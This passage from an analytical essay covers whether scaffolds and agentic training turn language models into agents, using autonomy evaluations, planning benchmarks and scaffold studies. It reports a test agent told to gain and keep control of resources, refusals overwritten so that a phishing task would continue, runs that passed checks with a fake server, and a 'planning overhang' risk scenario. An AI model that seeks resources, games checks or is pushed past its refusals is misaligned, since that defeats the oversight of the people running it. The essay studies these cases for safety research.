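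ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had meanwhile been testing GPT-4 more carefully. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. All used the basic loop, and three of the four could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of themselves. The simplest agent's standing prompt gave it the ultimate goal to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible".

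The researchers wanted to know how close such agents were to earning money, renting computers and copying themselves without human help. They chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than doing all this, from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a student's university login with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. When a model refused, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue.

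The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they failed in all three parts of planning. In the email task, one agent delegated the research on the student without mentioning the university, and so gathered information about someone else with the same name. The Claude agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash. It tried to test this with a command that would have shut the program down if the real program had been on that machine.

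The agents had the most trouble revising their plans. One agent, looking on Wikipedia for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, didn't scroll down far enough and decided to wait until the results were out. On a different task, the same agent gave up searching for credentials after one guess. For one of the four agents, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop. The agents did recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative.

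These old tests are still useful because GPT-4 is closer to a non-agentic model than the models in today's agents are. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, but Kinniment and colleagues did not train it further for agent work. They warned that their results did not establish an upper limit on what GPT-4 could do with a better scaffold or more training. The released version completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had not aimed the additional training at such tasks.

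A year later the results were much the same. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials on similar tasks, although most runs completed individual steps such as logging in to a remote computer. A few runs passed the automatic check without completing the task. In one, the model set up a web server that accepted requests in the right format but had no language model behind it.

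### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought such failures should be expected. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish knowledge about planning from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that works. A language model can list what a wedding needs, and the list looks like a plan. But an executable plan also has to handle conflicts between its parts, such as when the caterer wants a guest count before the invitations have gone out. The paper in effect accepts premise 1 of the scaffold argument and denies premise 3.

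Kambhampati and colleagues drew their evidence largely from PlanBench, their own group's benchmark of puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering packages. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems when the prompt used ordinary words, but none when the prompt gave the same actions misleading names. Changing the names doesn't affect conventional planning programs, so they concluded that the models were probably retrieving familiar plans rather than working out new ones.

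Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using the model as a source of candidate plans. A set of outside critics checks each plan, and the program sends their objections back to the model until every critic approves. This is an evaluator loop like those in the previous section, so it works only if the model eventually proposes a correct plan. Someone also has to give the critics an accurate description of the world. The model can help draft this description, but Kambhampati and colleagues want people to verify it.

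PlanBench scores have since risen sharply. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a scaffold, averages 97% on four of the benchmark's problem sets, including two with disguised names. A scaffold that states each problem in PDDL, the formal language of automated planning, adds almost nothing to that score, but it helps weaker planners, raising GPT-5 mini from 77% to 92%. So a scaffold can improve a plan, at least when the problem has exact rules that a program can work with.

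PlanBench is also easy by the standards of the field. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Its 360 new problems covered eight domains. The models had no tools, and each had to produce a complete plan, which a separate program checked.

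| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could still recognise four of the eight domains from their structure when the names were random, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with the original ones. The conventional planners needed far less computing power and did better in some domains, such as one about planetary rovers. Even so, the claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for problems of this type.

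The result matters for non-agentic models because Karnofsky's tool would also supply a plan on request, with no loop and no tools. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. That training isn't the same as practice at using tools, but it does make GPT-5 somewhat different from a pure text predictor.

These problems test the first two planning abilities but not the third. The prompt lists every object and rule, and each action has the effect the rules specify, so the model never has to revise a plan because of a surprise. Good scores also don't carry over to every kind of puzzle. On *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about topological relations in space, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on reasoning tasks and 49.8% on planning tasks, and every other model also scored lower on planning. The planning tasks may simply be harder, but models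 still have plenty of room to improve on them.

### The growth of the time horizon

METR's tests do include surprises, since the agents work with real software. METR (2026) puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about a 270-fold increase in roughly three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The agents of 2023 had stalled because they adapted poorly to their mistakes.

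Eight doublings overstate the change somewhat, because about three of them fall between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, and progress is slower on tasks without them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. One was to design a new test of AI systems, which requires foreseeing how the test might mislead. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

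Results from inside AI companies are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Part of the gap may exist because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster.

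Even the lower figures are far beyond what Auto-GPT achieved, but they don't show what a scaffold would add to a non-agentic model. Developers trained the recent models on multi-step tasks and tool use, while GPT-4 had much less of this training. The time horizon rose because of that training, better general ability and better scaffolds, and METR's figures can't separate their effects. The same caveat applies to the 2026 hacking incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems, mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

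### Describing a plan and carrying it out

The argument that a scaffold cannot make up for poor planning does not seem to show that non-agentic models are safe because they have no goals in their weights. If a model plans too badly to be dangerous in a loop, it is safe because it is weak, and an equally weak model trained as an agent would be about as safe. If it plans well on request, someone can put the request in a loop.

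One answer is that describing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, so a model might be a good adviser and still a poor agent. A person can write a sound guide to selling a house and then handle a difficult buyer badly. In the 2023 tests, one agent narrated the steps of the email task without doing them. Another was supposed to write a program for a new agent but instead gave advice on how to do it.

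A scaffold can deal with the narrating, for instance by rejecting any reply that contains no command. Execution is a harder problem because it consists of hundreds of small decisions about situations that no plan mentions. People publish many finished plans but few complete records of their work, with every failed command and wrong guess left in, so a model trained only on text has probably seen far more plans than records of this kind. It may write an excellent plan for moving the customer records and still respond badly to an unfamiliar error on the fortieth command.

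But the distinction is weaker than the house-selling example suggests. A program running in a loop can prompt the model for advice at every decision, so the model only has to describe the next step and the program runs the commands. Carrying out a plan requires nothing else. A model that could describe the right next step in every situation would therefore also be a competent agent, whatever its training. So the two skills differ in the range of situations the model handles well, and the difference should be smaller for a better predictor.

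A person can also make up for this weakness in planning by following the model's plan by hand, noticing surprises and coming back with questions, though the work then moves at human speed. The weakness therefore does provide protection when a model's advice is good only at the start of a job, but how much depends on the model. To measure it, a developer has to run the model in a loop, because a test of its written plans may show only how well it advises.

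### The planning overhang

A counterargument holds that good planners without agency are themselves dangerous. In older accounts of AI risk, the first agents would be poor planners with little influence, and people would have some time to learn from their failures. But if excellent non-agentic planners already exist when the first agents appear, even a mediocre agent can consult them. Some people call this a "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates until new software can suddenly use it.

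The argument raises a concern about making predictors more reliable. Raising a model's planning from slightly below human level to human level does little for people, who can already plan that well, but a lot for an agent that couldn't. On this view, it might even be better to develop agents sooner and hold back planners, so that the first agents with harmful goals are weak.

The overhang alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. An agent that consults a planner still has to describe its situation accurately, ask the right question and act on the answer. Its own mistakes would still compound over a long plan, even if the plan is good. Defenders can consult the same planner, and its operator can watch for suspicious requests unless the weights are public or stolen. Developing agents sooner would also make the harm they do happen sooner, and people might not learn from it.

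The overhang also requires a period when planners are strong and agents are weak. That period has been short for commercial models, because developers trained the same models to reason and to use tools, and planning scores and time horizons rose together. The worry applies more to a project like Scientist AI if it succeeds. Its developers would have a very accurate predictor that they kept from acting, and an outside agent with access to the predictor could make better plans without being trained further.

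## How much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold

An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, the program around the model. Testing a single combination can't separate their effects, so researchers run several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

```
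score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + fit
```

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all the scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average across all the models. Fit, which statisticians call an interaction, is the part of a score that those two effects don't explain. For example, a model fits a scaffold poorly if it fails there while every other model does well. The analysis squares the effects before adding them up, so if models differ three times as much as scaffolds do, models account for about nine times as much of the variance.

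### The study of AI scientists

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used this design on agents that do scientific work. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in more than 25,000 runs. The tasks came from eight domains, such as simulating molecules, planning a chemical synthesis and identifying unknown ions in a solution. Most domains had versions of different scope, and the wider ones left more choices to the agent.

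Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next tool call in one stream of text, and the program picks out the call. In the other, as in Codex, the model's provider converts the tool call into a structured record.

The models also answered separate sets of questions testing their knowledge of each domain and their reasoning about it. Ríos-García and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict success from these abilities, the domain and scope, the scaffold, and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

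The first figure gives some support to premises 1 and 3 of the scaffold argument. Reasoning ability, measured by answering questions without a loop, correlated with success as an agent in every domain and at every scope. But there were only three models, so the ability scores may do little more than identify which model was used.

The 1.5% is easy to misread, because the equation has no term for the fit between model and scaffold. The paper's detailed results show why this matters. They cover 17 combinations of domain and scope, which give these averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

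| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The scaffold made little difference to two of the models, but GPT-OSS-120B did eight times as well with tool calling as with the other scaffold. It ranks ahead of GPT-4o with tool calling and last with the other scaffold. Differences between models account for about 77% of the variation among these six averages, differences between scaffolds for 5%, and how well particular models and scaffolds work together for 18%.

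These shares also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models' share drops to about 3%, fit makes up 55%, and the scaffolds' share rises to 42%, even though the scaffolds are the same. So a share of variance describes one set of models and scaffolds, not how much scaffolds matter in general.

Formatting errors probably caused much of GPT-OSS-120B's trouble. About 41% of its runs contained malformed output, such as a missing closing tag, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately left out the usual fixes, such as asking the model to try again. A few more lines of code might have recovered many of those runs.

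Both scaffolds were also simple loops with the same tools, so the study compares two ways of writing a tool call and has no condition in which the model works without a loop. It also leaves out separate planners, stored notes, reviewers and teams of models. When a history grew too long, the program cut older tool results and other messages from outside the model to 100 characters. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve. This is in tension with their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the faults they found. One of those faults was that agents ignored evidence they had gathered, which happened in 68% of the runs examined for reasoning.

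Their best evidence for that conclusion comes from another experiment, in which they inserted part of a successful earlier run into the agent's history and let it continue. On routine tasks, such as building a program to predict a material's properties, one or two good opening steps were enough to improve the results. When the agent had to plan a synthesis or identify an unknown substance, the results improved only if the inserted part included all but the last step or two of the run. This experiment is a stronger test of what context can add than the comparison of the two loops, but it doesn't test the effect of adding a reviewer or a better memory.

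### Larger differences on other tests

Other studies varied more of the scaffold and found larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.

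The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1 questions.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest difference is for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That comparison leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's software handled web pages, and counting those runs as wrong halves the difference to 14 points. Leaving them out may overstate the benefit of the more elaborate scaffolds if the fault occurred mostly on hard questions that required many pages.

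The ReAct version also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount. The tools may therefore explain much of the 28 points, and the division into roles may explain little.

The comparison is cleaner for Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models. On Level 1 it scored 22.6% when it had to write the whole plan first, clearly less than it scored with the same tools and the planner, actor and rater. A weak planner may do worse when the scaffold commits it to an early plan.

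*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports an even larger difference. Its benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks in which an agent must get a published paper's code to run and then reproduce a result. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source scaffolds. The model maker's own scaffold is Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Opus models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Maker's own scaffold |
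|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus looks far superior if the two models are compared only in CORE-Agent, but they are about equal when each runs in its maker's scaffold. The amount of reasoning allowed differed between some combinations of model and scaffold, but that doesn't explain the 44-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, where the setting was the same.

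One task shows how such a difference can arise. The agent had to rerun a paper's program for classifying data and report its accuracy. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the program, found that it crashed because a file path was too long, changed one setting and got the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 also had broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them and completed the task. So part of the scaffold's effect came from an ordinary fault in the setup, which did less harm to a model that fixed it.

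Nadgir and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Agents that diagnosed a problem and fixed it directly succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. Agents used direct fixes in 82% of cases in Codex CLI but only 49% in CORE-Agent.

A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With the best of three scaffolds chosen for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both have scored 100%. That score overstates what the scaffolds contribute, because three attempts in a single scaffold would also solve more tasks than one attempt. Also, nobody knows beforehand which scaffold to choose. The results still show that a failure in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model can't do the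 task.

### Models in their makers' scaffolds

A model may do better in a scaffold that its developers used during training. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten long scenarios, such as building a board game in stages. It ran six models in its own general scaffold and in those that Anthropic and OpenAI supply to programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the general scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's. It trailed GPT-5.2 by 6.6 points in the general scaffold but led it by 17.8 in Anthropic's.

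Li and colleagues call this a home advantage, and suggest that Anthropic's training suited Claude to the tools and prompts in Anthropic's scaffold. But GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios. Two Chinese open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's scaffold. Their developers may have trained them to work with it, as Li and colleagues suspect, or the scaffold may simply be good. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code. A home advantage is plausible, but these results don't establish how common or large it is.

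If training does explain it, part of the "scaffold effect" comes from the model's weights. Anthropic's scaffold raised Claude's score by 20 points, but the same scaffold might do little for a model that was never trained with its tools. The result is therefore poor evidence of what a scaffold would add to a non-agentic model.

### Whether rankings of models survive a change of scaffold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) included the missing term for fit. It used 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that new tasks of the same kind would produce the same ranking. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. It fell to between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models alone, which also had to hold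 in other scaffolds.

More tasks barely help with this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

```
M / (M + F/k)
```

where M is the variance due to the models, F is the variance due to fit, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and F are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks it has. On the data Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. The scaffold effect itself doesn't appear in the formula, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

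These estimates are rough because the nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all the runs used only two or three scaffolds each. But their range is wide enough to show that the choice of scaffold hardly affects which model looks best on some benchmarks and largely determines it on others.

### How the results fit together

The 1.5% and the 28 points measure different things. Ríos-García and colleagues' 1.5% is an estimate of the average effect of switching between two similar loops, as a share of the variation among very unequal models. Starace's 28 points is the largest difference between scaffolds for any one model, and those scaffolds also had different tools. Both results can be right, because a scaffold may have a small average effect and still make a large difference to one model.

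A scaffold can also change the result most when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. If a model fails or solves every task in every scaffold, its scores can't differ between scaffolds. In the AI scientist study, all six combinations scored zero on one version of the microscope task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score with both scaffolds on building a model of a surface.

This helps explain why the spread doesn't consistently narrow as models improve. Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, that prediction held at Level 1, where the spread fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2. Even the Level 1 trend disappears if the runs that failed because of the software fault count as wrong.

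Other comparisons also give mixed results. Starace cites an older estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of the model and 62.2% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, scored almost the same on that benchmark in mini-SWE-agent and in the far larger OpenHands. But the even newer GPT-5.4 had the 44-point difference on CORE-Bench. Better models seem to need less help with tasks they have mastered, while the choice of scaffold still matters on harder ones.

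Many of these gains come from removing an obstacle to something the model could already do. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) describes agents that often failed SWE-bench tasks because they saved their changes in the wrong order and then submitted an empty file. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. In a data-analysis benchmark, agents often tested a statistical model on the same data they had used to build it. The language model could test it properly, but did so reliably only when the scaffold included an instruction to do so. Search guided by an evaluator is different, because it can produce answers that the model would almost never give in one attempt.

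ReCreate also finds such improvements automatically. A second agent reads the logs of earlier runs, works out why they failed, and edits the prompts, tools and procedures without changing the model's weights. Hao and colleagues report that scaffolds built this way from a minimal starting scaffold beat human-designed agents across four domains. This supports premise 2, that scaffolds are cheap to build, because adapting an agent to new work takes less expert labour. The method requires tasks whose results a program can check.

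A model's low score in one scaffold doesn't put a reliable upper limit on how dangerous it could be. The relevant score is the one it would get in the best scaffold a determined user could find, which on some tasks would be tens of points higher. Whether a better model would add more than a better scaffold depends on the test. In the AI scientist study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher average than both other models in either loop. On CORE-Bench, moving GPT-5.4 from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI raised the score by 44 points, while keeping CORE-Agent and replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 49.

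### The missing experiment

These studies compare scaffolds on models that developers had already prepared for such use. Every model had training beyond text prediction, and every condition had some kind of loop. The studies therefore can't show how much a loop adds to a model that nobody trained to act, which is the case the scaffold argument is about.

Narasimhan's static-analysis test, described earlier, came closer because it compared a tool loop with a single reply. The largest model did worse in the loop, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and the questions suited a single reply.

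A direct test would use a series of base models, which have learned only to predict text, from weak to very strong. Each model would attempt the same tasks with and without a loop. The tasks would have to be possible both ways. For a software repair, the single prompt could contain all the relevant files, and the loop could let the model open them and run the tests. The single-reply condition should also get several attempts, so that both conditions use about the same amount of computing. The quantity of interest is

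```
gain from the loop = score in the loop - score without it
```

The experimenters would then repeat everything with copies of the same models given agentic training (practice on multi-step tasks with tools). They would measure capability by something other than agent tasks, such as how well each base model predicts unseen text.

If the gain grew with capability in the base models and approached the gain in the trained copies, that would strongly support premise 3. Keeping a powerful model free of agentic training would then provide little protection once someone added a loop. If instead the base models' answers improved but their gain stayed near zero while the trained copies' gain rose, agentic training would be supplying something that better prediction does not. That would be good evidence for a safety margin in non-agentic models, at least up to the level of capability tested. It would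 not rule out a sudden rise in the base models' gain just above that level.

The experiment would be hard to run fairly. A base model continues documents rather than following instructions, so the scaffold would have to present each task as something like the record of a skilled programmer's terminal session. If the model did badly, the cause might be the prompt. The experimenters would therefore have to try several scaffolds on each model, since the results above show that a poorly matched scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. They would also have to check the training text for records of AI agents at work. Recent collections of web pages may contain many, and a model trained on thousands of them has already had some training in predicting an agent's next step, even if nobody intended it.

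## Training agency into the weights

Developers can also train the model itself to act as an agent. In agentic training, a model attempts multi-step tasks inside a scaffold, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actions it took in successful runs more likely. The model learns to run the tests before finishing, or to try something else after an error, so the scaffold no longer has to enforce these behaviors.

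### One training cycle

Suppose the task is the leap-year repair, with hidden tests to decide whether it worked. One cycle of reinforcement learning might go like this:

1. The training program makes eight copies of the project, each in its own sandbox.
2. The model attempts the repair separately in each copy, inside an ordinary scaffold.
3. When an attempt ends, the program runs the hidden tests. The run gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
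4. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight runs from each run's own reward.
5. It changes the weights slightly. The model's words and commands become more likely if the result was positive and less likely if it was negative.
6. The next cycle uses the changed model and other tasks.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses one such method, GRPO, to train a nine-billion-parameter model in SWE-agent, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

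If two of the eight runs succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Perhaps the model reran the tests after its first edit in both successful runs, while in the failed runs it stopped after that edit or kept trying to open a file that didn't exist. The update makes rerunning the tests more likely and the other two habits less likely. It also reinforces any useless command that happened to appear in a successful run, but over thousands of tasks these effects tend to cancel out, because useless commands appear in failed runs too.

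If all eight runs fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SERA* that a model that starts too weak may therefore improve slowly or not at all. Many developers instead begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a stronger model, the teacher, by learning to predict its recorded runs. This needs no reward, but the model seldom ends up much better than its teacher.

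Both methods address the failures that made small models dependent on their scaffolds, such as malformed tool calls, repeated commands and stopping early. Neither can restore an instruction that the scaffold has dropped from the prompt. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, so a model may learn to exploit a gap in the tests, like the robot that flipped the Lego brick.

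### Base models in an agent's loop

No published study has run the full experiment described in the previous section, but Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a large part of it in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They put six base models into existing scaffolds without changing the models' weights. They presented each task as the record of a working session, which began with three steps from another model's run. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution. The base model then continued for up to 30 steps. If it tried to submit without editing anything, or repeated a command, it got one hint.

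On SWE-bench Verified, the base models solved 7% to 38% of the problems in SWE-agent and 4% to 39% in OpenHands. The format of the record made a large difference. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when the whole record had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when the record mixed ordinary notes with tagged commands.

So a scaffold alone can make some base models fairly competent at programming. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the models may have seen some of the problems in training. "Base model" has also become a loose term, because some developers now add records of agents at work to the training data before the stage they call post-training.

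Qin and colleagues show how much such records can matter by testing their own model in SWE-agent at successive stages of its training. After general training on text, about 80% of its tool calls were valid. The next stage added question-and-answer and instruction-following data, and the share rose to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the problems. The third stage introduced records of agents' runs, and the model's score rose to 27%. It also edited code by itself and ran tests more often, and got stuck in loops less. This study comes closest to comparing a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an agent-trained model in one scaffold, but the third stage also lengthened the text the model trained on from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the records may not account for the whole gain.

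Qin and colleagues also compared two of the six base models with their fully trained versions. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Tested its work | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
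| Submitted explicitly | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Left no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models already tested their work in most runs, but they usually did nothing useful when a test failed. The trained versions were about twice as likely to revise the code, which raises r, the fraction of mistakes the system repairs. Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the trained models ran in the standard scaffold and the base models in the adapted one. The trained models' further training also covered much more than agent work.

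These base models also succeed often enough to be trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-30B, one of the weakest, solved 7% of the problems on an average attempt. Over eight attempts, it solved 24% at least once and none all eight times. If training used eight runs per task, about a quarter of those problems would therefore give the model both successes and failures to learn from.

None of this measures the gain from the loop, because Qin and colleagues did not test models without one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) made that comparison on a narrower task, in which a model had to write a missing method in Django, a large Python project. Agent-trained models beat the untrained model in the same loop. But SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for SWE-agent, scored 39.6 with ten steps, 63.5 with 75 steps, and 66.6 with no loop when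 the prompt contained the relevant file. On this task, which fits into one reply, the extra steps only brought the trained agent close to its single-reply score. A seven-billion-parameter version did far better in the loop (24.5) than without it (5.9), so small models may depend on the setting they trained in.

### What it costs to fine-tune an open model

Shen and colleagues started from Qwen 3-32B, an open model that could already call tools, and trained it to imitate runs by the larger open model GLM-4.6. To produce each task, they gave GLM-4.6 a vague request to fix some type of bug near a randomly chosen function. A description of the resulting change became the task for a second run. With a 32,000-token context window, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 49.5%. GLM-4.6 scored 60.8%.

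Shen and colleagues needed about $2,000, or 40 days on a single GPU, to train a model that beat earlier fully open agents, including the cost of generating the training runs. Matching Devstral Small 2, an open model that scores about 50%, took about $9,000. They could also train a specialist on 8,000 runs in one project for $1,300. Their Django specialist did as well on Django problems as its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air (52.2% against 51.2%).

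In tests with up to 7,400 training runs, the model learned as much from runs that failed to reproduce the intended change as from those that succeeded. Shen and colleagues suggest that a failed run still shows how to turn a request into an edit. If so, this kind of training mostly teaches a way of working and adds little knowledge about any particular bug.

Imitation doesn't always help. The same Qwen model reached only 25.6% after training on an earlier collection, SWE-smith, with Claude 3.7 as the teacher. But several other groups report large gains.

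| Work | Starting model | Training | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) | Qwen2.5-72B, base | imitation of successful runs | 43.0% |
| *Hindsight Hint Distillation* | GLM-4.5-Air, base | imitation of successful runs | 35.2% |
| *SWE-Dev* (2025) | 32-billion-parameter model | tuning on agents' runs | 36.6%, about 30 points above the starting model |
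| *SWE-TRACE* (2026) | Qwen3-4B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 38.9% |
| *SWE-TRACE* | Qwen3-30B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.5% |

The first two rows matter most for the scaffold argument, because those models went from predicting text to acting as agents by imitation alone. *SWE-TRACE* also reports that the trained four-billion-parameter model does far better in mini-SWE-agent than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an untuned coding model eight times its size that solved 9.0%. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is from an older generation, and a low score can also mean that a model and scaffold fit badly.

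Reinforcement learning usually costs more. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches the performance of one reinforcement learning system at a twenty-sixth of the price, and they note that reinforcement learning requires sandboxes and specialised software. Even so, each run in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or one to two days on a machine with eight GPUs. Shen and colleagues' figures imply a price of roughly $2 per GPU-hour, which would put each run at $350 to $840, though these runs used newer chips that probably cost more to rent.

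Nearly all this evidence is about programming, where public projects supply many tasks and a program can score the attempts. Someone training an agent to negotiate leases would have far fewer records for it to imitate and no quick way to test whether it succeeded.

### From single answers to an agent

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a model trained to give good single answers becomes an agent, which is closer to the worry about non-agentic models. They first trained the base model Qwen2.5-72B for a fixed pipeline, in which it names the file to change and then writes the repair in one reply. They then trained both the original base model and the resulting model to imitate up to 5,016 agent runs in SWE-agent.

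The improved model, which was better at answering, needed about 100 of those runs to equal the best score that the base model reached with all 5,016. With all of them, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference in agentic training was somewhat smaller than the run counts suggest, because an early stage of the improved model's training included some synthetic examples of agents at work.

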